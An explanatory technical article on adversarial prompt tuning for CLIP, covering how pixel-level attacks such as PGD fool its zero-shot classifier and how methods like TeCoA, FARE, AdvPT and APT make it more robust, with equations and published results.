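# Adversarial prompt tuning for making the image encoders of vision-language models more robust

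## How CLIP classifies images, how attacks fool it, and what a learned prompt is

Adversarial prompt tuning is a family of methods for making vision-language models harder to fool with tampered images. A vision-language model is a neural network trained on pictures and text together. The models discussed here label a picture by checking which of several short descriptions fits it best. An attacker who computes the right change to the pixels, one too small to see, can make such a model choose a wrong description almost every time. The established remedy is to retrain the network on attacked images, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Adversarial prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and trains a small set of extra input vectors, called the prompt, so that the model still labels attacked images correctly. The protection depends a good deal on whether the attacker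 knows the prompt and whether they know about any cleaning the image goes through first. Nearly all the research uses one model, CLIP.

### Classification by comparing embeddings

At OpenAI, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a text. The model consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time. It raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers the similarity between that image and every other text in the batch. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles.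 Their lengths play no part.)

Classifying with the finished model needs no further training, which is why the literature calls it zero-shot. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns the $K$ sentences into embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The image encoder turns the picture $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$. The probability of class $i$ is then

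$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f(x))/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f(x))/\tau)}$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest value. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. CLIP learned it during training, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the result as a multiplication of every cosine by 100, which amounts to $\tau = 0.01$.

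Multiplying the cosines by 100 turns small differences between them into large differences in probability. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog sentence, 0.25 with the cat sentence and 0.20 with a sentence about cars. The scaled values are 28, 25 and 20, and the formula gives 95% for dog, 5% for cat and almost 0% for car. An attacker who lowers the dog cosine by 0.03 and raises the cat cosine by 0.03 gets 95% for cat.

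The wording of the sentences also matters. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, one weight vector per class, which CLIP applies to the image embedding. Changing a sentence therefore changes the classifier. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." instead of using it alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

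### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

An adversarial example is an image $z$ that stays close to an original image $x$ with label $y$ and still gets a wrong label. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, state this for CLIP as two conditions, which in the notation above read

$$\arg\max_{k}\,\cos(w_k,f(z))\neq y,\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm in the second condition is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Ordinary image files store each colour channel in 256 brightness levels, so $\varepsilon = 4/255$ allows a shift of up to four levels. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and say that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255.

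CLIP has almost no resistance to attack. In the same tests, a large version, ViT-L/14 (a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence), correctly classified 74.9% of clean ImageNet images and 0.0% of images attacked at 2/255. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu and Zhang (2026), reports that a ten-step attack at 1/255 reduced a smaller CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects.

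The standard way to find such images is projected gradient descent, PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model with weights $\theta$ is wrong about the label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}$ then moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back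 to the edge of that range. The set $\mathcal S$ defines the permitted changes, here those of at most $\varepsilon$. PGD-40 repeats this step forty times, often from a random starting point within the permitted range. A single step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though later work qualified this conjecture.

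### Two things an attacker can aim for

The attacker chooses the loss $L$, and with CLIP there are two natural options. The attacker can push the embedding of the altered image as far as possible from the embedding of the clean one, maximising some distance $D(f(x'),f(x))$. Or they can push that embedding away from the text embedding of the correct class, for example by maximising $-\log p(y\mid x')$. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe both options in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, the paper that introduced AdvPT, a method that tunes the text prompt on stored embeddings of attacked images.

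Pushing an image's embedding away from its clean embedding requires no labels or text, so the attacked image is the same whatever prompt the defender uses. This is a slightly less direct way to cause errors, since the embedding can move some distance and still be closest to the right sentence. Pushing the embedding away from the correct text targets the error directly, but the gradient then depends on the text embeddings, so the attacker has to choose which ones to use. If the defender has replaced "a photo of a" with a learned prompt that the attacker doesn't know, the attack is computed with class vectors that the model no longer uses.

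Zhang and colleagues use PGD-40 to push an image's embedding away from its clean embedding, and AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, to push it away from the correct text. Their two columns of results therefore differ in both the attack's goal and its strength, so a gap between them can't be attributed to either one alone.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may be able to make a limited number of queries. The usual black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on a model they do have and hopes it also fools the target. This often works with CLIP because its weights are public and many systems contain the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked images at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo,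 a model that writes captions using CLIP's image encoder, then passed them to LLaVA, which pairs the same encoder with a different language model. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5.

"White-box" can mean different things when a defence has several parts. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the architecture and weights of both encoders but no knowledge of the prompt tuning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used set of guidelines. They ask for an attacker who knows the full workings of the defence, following the old rule in cryptography that security should not rest on a secret method, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They do allow a defender to keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and cannot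 be extracted by querying the system. A learned prompt is small and fairly easy to replace, but it is less certain to stay secret, since an attacker who knows the training method and has similar data can train their own prompt and attack that.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after a defence is complete, using everything known about that defence. Researchers insist on adaptive attacks because of results like those of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences came from leading conferences, and each had already been through some attempt at an adaptive test.

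Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given $\varepsilon$, and it can't be interpreted without knowing both. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack on the same images can lower it.

PGD is sometimes a poor attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. They demonstrated this on one published defence by dividing the model's output scores, or logits, by a constant.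 The predictions stayed the same, but PGD, which had been ineffective, now worked. They replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. It subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the correct class's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and reverses the sign. The loss therefore rises as the correct class's margin shrinks, and becomes positive once the model predicts the wrong label. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant does not change the loss.

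AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, by over 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test for new defences. It is not an adaptive attack, so running it on CLIP with the hand-written prompt, when the defender uses a different prompt, still simulates an attacker who does not know the defence.

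### Adversarial training and TeCoA

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

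This takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the image encoder. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, and the largest vision transformer in the CLIP series already took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues consider this much computation untenable for models of this size. That is true of training from scratch, but adapting a trained CLIP takes far less. Schlarmann and colleagues ran two passes over ImageNet with ten-step PGD and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. Their estimate is consistent with two passes over 1.28 million images, times eleven, compared with 32 passes over 400 million. For CLIP, at least, the stronger objection to adversarial training is that it reduces accuracy elsewhere.

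The main method of this kind is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022). It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet and keeps the text encoder fixed. The loss is the cross-entropy over cosine similarities between the attacked image and the class sentences, so the attack pushes the image away from its correct sentence and training pulls it back. Using sentences instead of class numbers is meant to preserve the link between the two encoders, so that the robustness carries over to classes outside the training set. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

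The original TeCoA recipe was mild, with two PGD steps, $\varepsilon=1/255$ and ten passes over the data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that ten PGD steps, two passes and a different optimiser work better, so the TeCoA baseline may be stronger in some papers than in others. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still compares against TeCoA, alongside six newer fine-tuning methods.

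Schlarmann and colleagues identify two faults in TeCoA. It trains against attacks on the match between images and class sentences, but it uses only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, and nothing stops it from distorting the embeddings that other classes depend on. Also, because cosine similarity ignores length, the embeddings can stretch or shrink arbitrarily, which harms systems that use them directly. Their alternative, FARE, drops the text and trains against attacks that shift the image's embedding. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the one that the original CLIP gives for the clean image. The table gives both methods' average accuracies in per cent for ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, under the two PGD-type attacks from AutoAttack.

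| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked, ε = 2/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA's gain from zero to over 40% is large, but so is its loss of 13 to 19 points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet itself, the clean accuracy of the version trained at 2/255 rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, while on a dataset of car models it fell from 77.9% to 50.1%.

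### Learned prompts

Prompt learning began as a way to raise accuracy on unattacked images. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) noted that CLIP is sensitive to wording. Adding the word "a" before the class name raised its accuracy on Caltech101 by more than five percentage points. Finding good wording by hand is slow, so their method, CoOp (context optimization), automates the search.

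A text encoder does not work on words directly. It first looks up a vector for each word or word fragment, 512 numbers long in the CLIP models they used, and processes the sequence of vectors. CoOp puts trainable vectors in the places where "a photo of a" would have gone, so that the input for class $i$ is

$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\dots[V]_M[\mathrm{CLASS}_i].$$

The vectors $[V]_1,\dots,[V]_M$ start random. For each labelled training image, CoOp computes the class probabilities with the earlier formula, measures the cross-entropy loss, and sends the gradient back through the text encoder to the vectors. Training changes only the vectors and leaves both encoders frozen. With the default $M=16$, the prompt has 8,192 numbers, compared with about 63 million weights in the base text encoder. The vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, which makes them flexible but hard to interpret. All classes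 usually share one prompt, though CoOp can learn a separate one for each class.

With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by around 15 points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 on satellite photographs. Its prompts did less well on classes not in the training data, and *MSGCoOp* (2025) describes this weakness as the starting point for much of the later work.

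A text prompt of this kind changes the class vectors $w_i$ but not the image embedding $f(x)$. As a defence, it can shift the boundaries between classes so that more of the attacked embeddings are classified correctly. But if an attack gives a picture of a cat the same embedding as a picture of a dog, no text prompt can separate the two.

Visual prompts work on the image side. In the simplest version, from *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022), the prompt is a single learned pattern of pixels that the user adds to every image before the frozen model processes it. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead inserts learned vectors into the sequence of patches inside a vision transformer. The "shallow" variant does this only at the first layer, while the "deep" variant inserts new vectors at every layer and discards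 the previous layer's output at those positions. For a transformer with 86 million parameters, 50 prompt vectors at the first layer add 0.04% to the parameter count, and 50 at every layer add 0.53%. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) also covers variants in which a small network generates a different prompt for each image.

A visual prompt changes the image embedding, so it can in principle do things that a text prompt cannot. But training it against attacks takes more computation, because each new attack has to run through the image encoder, even if the encoder is frozen. It is also not clearly the better choice. Mao and colleagues found that visual prompts did better than fine-tuning the encoder when their adversarial loss didn't use text guidance, but that fine-tuning did better when it did.

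### Where a defence can act

All of these defences fit into one expression. For an attacked image $x'$, the similarity score of class $i$ is

$$\cos\big(f_\theta(h(x')),\,g(V,c_i)\big),$$

where $h$ is any processing of the image before classification, $f_\theta$ is the image encoder with weights $\theta$, and $g$ is the text encoder, which receives the prompt vectors $V$ and the class name $c_i$. The defender can change $h$, $\theta$ or $V$.

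Changing $h$ means treating the image: resizing it at random, say, or purification, which tries to remove the adversarial noise before the encoder receives the picture. The aim, as Zhang and colleagues put it, is to bring the embedding of the treated image close to that of the clean one. No part of CLIP needs retraining. (Some newer methods make a similar correction to the embedding after the encoder has produced it. In the comparison by Fu and Zhang one of these, COLA, reaches 77.2% robust accuracy on pet breeds where TeCoA reaches 38.4%, under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The survey does not specify whether the attacker knew of the correction.)

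Adversarial fine-tuning, as in TeCoA and FARE, changes $\theta$. It removes some of the weakness in the encoder itself, so every system that uses the encoder gets both the robustness and the loss of clean accuracy.

Adversarial prompt tuning changes $V$. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts three designs: a learned text prompt in front of two frozen encoders, a learned visual prompt with the hand-written text unchanged, and a trainable linear layer on top of a frozen image encoder. A visual prompt is hard to place in the scheme because it is built as a prompt but acts on the image's side of the cosine. A text prompt acts only on the text side, so a defender can combine one with a purified image or a fine-tuned encoder without altering either.

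## Tuning the text prompt on stored adversarial embeddings

AdvPT learns a text prompt of the same form as CoOp's, and Zhang and colleagues built it on CoOp's code. AdvPT fits the prompt's vectors to the embeddings of attacked images, whereas CoOp uses ordinary images. It computes these embeddings once, before training, and then reuses them.

### Building the store

The first stage attacks every training image with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. The attack ignores the image's label and looks for the permitted change that moves the embedding furthest from where it was:

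$$x_i'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le 8/255} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i),f(x')\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. An embedding is not a probability distribution, so its values must first be converted to positive numbers that sum to one, usually with a softmax. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack needs to start with a small random shift.

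The image encoder then turns each attacked image into an embedding $e_i'=f(x_i')$. Zhang and colleagues collect these embeddings in a matrix, the adversarial embedding bank, with one row per training image. For ViT-B/16, the smaller of the two CLIP models they used, each row has 512 numbers, compared with 150,528 for the original image at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Once the bank is complete, the image encoder is no longer needed for training.

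Reusing the embeddings is safe here because this kind of attack does not depend on the prompt. Attacking the same picture again after fifty more passes over the training data would have the same goal and produce much the same embedding. If the attack were aimed at the class text, each prompt update would move the target, and the stored embeddings would go out of date. The KL loss therefore makes the reuse possible. This approach also narrows the defence, because training uses only one attacked version of each picture, made by an attack that ignores the text.

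### Training the vectors

In the second stage, the text encoder processes one prompt per class, each made of the same 32 trainable vectors $V$ and a different class name $c_k$. This gives the class vectors $w_k(V)=g(V,c_k)$. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the bank:

$$\min_{V}\;-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(w_{y_i}(V),e_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(w_k(V),e_i')/\tau\big)}.$$

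Each training step draws a batch of rows from the bank and otherwise works as in CoOp: the gradient passes back through the frozen text encoder to the prompt vectors. On ViT-B/16, this trains 16,384 parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in batches of 32 on most datasets, and for 5 epochs in batches of 512 on ImageNet. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.005 for ViT-B/16 and 0.002 for the larger ViT-L/14. Because every embedding in the bank comes from an attacked image, the loss does not directly protect accuracy on clean images.

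After training, the user runs the text encoder once per class and keeps the resulting $K$ vectors. The user then needs the image encoder again, with its original weights, to embed new images. Classifying an image takes no longer than with plain CLIP.

### An example with invented vectors

Like any text prompt, the one AdvPT learns changes only the class vectors, not the image embeddings. The following example shows what this can and cannot achieve, using invented vectors with two dimensions instead of 512.

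A clean picture of a cat has the embedding (1, 0). With the hand-written prompt, the class vector for "cat" is (0.90, 0.436) and the one for "dog" is (0.60, 0.80). An attack moves the picture's embedding to (0.70, 0.714). Tuning then moves the cat vector to (0.75, 0.661) and the dog vector to (0.40, 0.917). All the vectors have length one, so the cosine of any two is their dot product. For example, the cosine of the attacked embedding and the original cat vector is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.714 × 0.436 ≈ 0.94.

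| Image and embedding | Hand-written prompt: cosine with cat, dog | Label | Tuned prompt: cosine with cat, dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat (1, 0) | 0.90, 0.60 | cat | 0.75, 0.40 | cat |
| Attacked cat (0.70, 0.714) | 0.94, 0.99 | dog | 1.00, 0.93 | cat |
| Cat under a new attack (0.45, 0.893) | 0.79, 0.98 | dog | 0.93, 1.00 | dog |
| Clean dog (0.64, 0.768) | 0.91, 1.00 | dog | 0.99, 0.96 | cat |

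The tuned prompt restores the correct label for the attacked cat, but a new attack that moves the embedding to (0.45, 0.893) causes the model to misclassify it again. With the hand-written prompt, the boundary between the two classes lies about 40° from the clean cat's embedding, and the first attack crosses it by turning the embedding 46°. Tuning moves the boundary to 54°, which the new attack crosses by turning the embedding 63°.

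The image encoder and ε determine whether an attacker can turn the embedding by 63°, and the prompt doesn't affect this. If no permitted change to the pixels turns this picture's embedding by more than 54°, the tuned prompt protects it against every attacker, including one who knows the prompt. Otherwise, the picture is safe only until an attacker looks for a change that turns the embedding further.

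Tuning also introduces the error in the last row, where a real dog that used to lie just on the dog side of the boundary now gets the label "cat".

The example has only two dimensions, whereas the real embeddings have 512, which gives an attack many more ways to move away from the clean embedding. Most of these don't lead towards the vector of another class, so an attack that only maximises the distance can use its budget on a long move that never crosses a boundary.

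### Results under PGD-40

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts with PGD-40 at ε = 16/255, which is twice the training budget and large enough to be visible. On ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised robust accuracy from 6.4% to 37.4% on Flowers, a dataset of flower species, and from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet. The attacker did not know the learned prompt and used the same KL loss as the attack that filled the bank.

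The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the hand-written prompt and then with AdvPT.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, attacked | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 71.4 → 87.6 | 6.4 → 37.4 | 79.3 → 97.6 | 20.1 → 56.0 |
| Pets (breeds) | 89.1 → 91.3 | 24.4 → 41.9 | 93.6 → 92.9 | 50.3 → 68.7 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 86.1 → 84.4 | 14.0 → 38.8 | 91.0 → 90.9 | 34.3 → 54.0 |
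| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.6 → 70.7 | 14.7 → 35.7 | 67.6 → 76.4 | 27.9 → 44.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.4 → 67.9 | 11.1 → 39.7 | 53.1 → 72.8 | 20.7 → 42.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 47.8 → 68.1 | 22.2 → 55.4 | 58.1 → 79.2 | 23.3 → 62.2 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.7 → 77.0 | 9.1 → 27.2 | 74.2 → 86.5 | 33.9 → 47.9 |
| ImageNet | 66.1 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 19.9 | 72.8 → 77.8 | 28.5 → 42.9 |

Averaged over the eight datasets, robust accuracy rises from 13.6% to 37.0% on ViT-B/16 and from 29.9% to 52.2% on ViT-L/14. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images, one per class, so chance could shift them by two or three points, but the gains are much larger.

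This attack seems mild for its budget, judging by the undefended results. With the hand-written prompt, ViT-L/14 correctly classifies 28.5% of the ImageNet pictures at 16/255. Schlarmann and colleagues, who aimed their attack at the class sentences, needed only an eighth of that budget to reduce the same model's accuracy to zero. Zhang and colleagues also aimed AutoAttack at the class text, which reduced accuracy to zero for undefended CLIP on all eight datasets and to between 4% and 29% for AdvPT on ViT-B/16.

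AdvPT's robustness therefore depends heavily on the attacker not knowing the prompt. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* found that the strongest attacks on CLIP are almost always those computed with the defender's own prompt. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker AdvPT's learned vectors, and AutoAttack removed nearly all of AdvPT's robustness with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The PGD-40 table is best taken as a measure of how well the prompt handles stronger versions of the attack it was trained on. The prompt does well on that measure, even though the test attack takes four times as many steps as the training attack, has twice the budget, and uses images that weren't in the training set.

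### Where the gain comes from

AdvPT trains its vectors on labelled images from each dataset, while the hand-written prompt is not trained. Clean accuracy also rises, by 10 points on average on ViT-B/16, even though training uses no clean embeddings. The higher robust accuracy could in principle be a side effect of fitting the dataset better.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPT with a linear probe, a trainable linear layer on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder. The probe also learns from the extra data, but without the defence. On seven datasets (all but ImageNet), the linear probe on ViT-B/16 averages 86.9% on clean images, well above AdvPT's 78.1%. Under PGD-40 it averages 7.5%, below both AdvPT (39.4%) and the hand-written prompt (14.6%). ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern, so fitting the dataset better does not bring robustness. However, the probe lacks both AdvPT's text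 encoder and its attacked training data, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Training a linear layer on the embedding bank would show whether the text encoder contributes anything.

CoOp makes a more controlled comparison, because its prompt has the same form and passes through the same text encoder. Only the training embeddings differ. AdvPT's robust accuracy is much higher than CoOp's, so the attacked embeddings account for most of the protection. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower, with a smaller gap on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/16. AdvPT improves clean accuracy over an untrained prompt, but the same vectors would do better on clean images if they had been fitted to clean images. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in ordinary adversarial training.

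They next tested the prompt trained on ImageNet on four altered versions of that dataset. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the hand-written prompt first.

| Test set | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
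|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6.2 → 16.3 | 25.6 → 38.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.7 → 10.1 | 16.8 → 20.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.3 → 22.0 | 34.3 → 43.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.9 → 9.4 | 20.7 → 25.8 |

Clean accuracy changes little, by between −1.4 and +3.2 points. Robustness improves on all four datasets, though by only about 3 to 5 points on drawings and on the hard photographs. All four datasets use some or all of ImageNet's classes, so the test measures robustness across different styles of pictures but not on classes that were absent from training.

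The number of vectors has little effect on robustness. On Pets, Zhang and colleagues varied it from 1 to 50 and concluded that the number of trainable values does not limit the method. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report a drop in robustness with a single vector but call it negligible. In adversarial training, by contrast, more trainable parameters usually improve robustness. A plausible reason for the difference is that finer control over the class vectors helps little once an attack has moved a cat's embedding among those of dogs.

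Zhang and colleagues also looked for the vocabulary entries closest to the learned vectors. These include "activated", "walked" and "burden" for Flowers, "stores", "sun" and "favorites" for Pets, and "therapists" and the digit 3 for the texture dataset. They link the lack of obvious meaning to non-robust features, which are pixel patterns that help a network predict the label but that people do not notice. This is weak evidence, because CoOp's vectors are also hard to interpret, and CoOp trains on clean images. The 2023 version did report that CoOp's nearest words tend to be more related to the dataset than AdvPT's, but the published version omits this comparison.

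### What the method costs

Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPT is more than 100 times as efficient as adversarial training. They compared it with ten-step adversarial training of the image encoder on Pets, using the same batch size and including the time needed to fill the bank. They write that AdvPT took at most a tenth of the time and was at least ten times as effective. The figure of 100 appears to be the product of these two ratios rather than a saving in time alone. Their charts of the training runs extend to about 1,500 seconds for AdvPT on ViT-B/16 and about 25,000 for adversarial training, a ratio of roughly 17.

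The second ratio uses a very poor baseline. In the same charts, robust accuracy under adversarial training stays between about 3% and 6% on ViT-B/16 and does not go much above 12% on ViT-L/14. CLIP with a hand-written prompt and no defence keeps 24.4% and 50.3%, respectively, on Pets under PGD-40. AdvPT's values in the charts are consistent with the same attack. If the charts do use it, adversarial training made both models less robust than no defence. This is probably due more to that training run than to adversarial training of CLIP in general, since TeCoA, which is a form of it, brings large gains.

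Fast AT, a form of adversarial training that attacks each image with one step instead of ten, also narrows the time gap with AdvPT. Zhang and colleagues plot the two methods' times on an axis that ends at 2,000 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 5,000 for ViT-L/14, so the times are of the same order of magnitude. AdvPT's remaining advantage over Fast AT is higher accuracy against an attacker who does not know the prompt.

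The group's later timing is easier to interpret because it measures only time. Zhang and colleagues trained each method on Pets for the same number of epochs, with the same batch size and on the same Nvidia A800 graphics processor. AdvPT took 34 minutes and TeCoA took 123, or 3.6 times as long. Because the number of epochs is fixed, the comparison does not show how long each method needs to reach a given level of robustness. TeCoA also takes far less time with the two attack steps of its original recipe than with ten, so the ratio depends on the number of steps.

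AdvPT is fast because it attacks each image only once. In the same table, methods that train visual prompts inside the image encoder also keep the encoder's weights frozen, but they took between 91 and 99 minutes, much closer to TeCoA's time than to AdvPT's. Freezing the weights doesn't save much time if every epoch needs new attacks.

Storing the embeddings saves more computation the longer training runs. Over 100 epochs, AdvPT computes one attack per image instead of the 100 that adversarial training computes. On ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues train for only 5 epochs, it reduces the number of attacks by a factor of five at most. It doesn't reduce the work on the text side, because every training step still runs one prompt per class forward and backward through the text encoder, or 37 prompts on Pets and 1,000 on ImageNet.

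## Tuning the text prompt against attacks made during training

AdvPT computes its attacks before it learns the prompt, so it doesn't train against an attacker who later obtains the prompt and targets the class vectors it produces. Li and colleagues' *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* introduced APT, which trains against this attacker. APT stands for adversarial prompt tuning, which is also the name of the whole family, but here it means only this method. It learns the same kind of text prompt as CoOp and AdvPT and keeps both encoders frozen, but unlike AdvPT, it generates new attacks on the images at every training step, using the current prompt.

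### A min-max problem over the prompt vectors

APT takes the standard adversarial training problem and puts the prompt vectors $V$ in the place of the model's weights:

$$\min_{V}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_V(y\mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $p_V$ is CLIP's usual class probability, computed with the class vectors $w_k(V)$. The prompt determines both the loss that training lowers and where the attack pushes the image. The attack moves the image's embedding away from $w_y(V)$ and towards the other class vectors, so the most damaging $\delta$ changes when $V$ changes.

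Each training step uses a batch of 32 images. The text encoder turns the current prompt into class vectors, and PGD perturbs each image in three steps of size $2\varepsilon/3$. The image encoder then embeds the attacked images, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss passes back through the text encoder to update $V$. The attacks on the next batch are computed against the updated prompt.

These repeated attacks account for much of the computation. With 16 training images per class, Li and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on every dataset except ImageNet, so APT attacked each image 200 times, whereas AdvPT would have attacked it once.

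The wording of the prompt alone affects robustness, and this finding led to the decision to train it. Averaged over 11 datasets, putting "this is a photo of a" in front of the class name gave a robust accuracy of 10.6% under PGD-100, while a string of random letters gave 8.5%. Each figure is the lowest that any of six attack prompts produced. The difference of about two points is small, but it came from hand-picked text with no training.

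### Which prompt the training attack should use

Li and colleagues compared three ways of generating the training attacks. The first always uses the prompt "a photo of a", regardless of the learned prompt. The second uses the current learned prompt, as described above. The third perturbs both the image and the prompt. After each step on the pixels, it also adds the gradient of the loss, times a step size $\alpha'$, to the prompt's word vectors to raise the loss.

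The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 11 datasets, with 16 training images per class and ε = 4/255. The test attack is PGD-100, and the attacker knows and uses the learned prompt. "Shared" means one set of 16 vectors for all classes, and "class-specific" means a separate set for each class. The hand-written prompt has 33.0% clean accuracy and 10.3% robust accuracy.

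| Prompt used in the training attack | Shared: clean, robust | Class-specific: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ("a photo of a") | 44.4, 12.3 | 43.5, 11.1 |
| Current | 51.1, 20.2 | 54.2, 20.7 |
| Perturbed with the image, α′ = 0.1 | 53.3, 18.0 | 55.1, 19.4 |
| Perturbed with the image, α′ = 0.001 | 51.6, 20.3 | 54.2, 20.7 |

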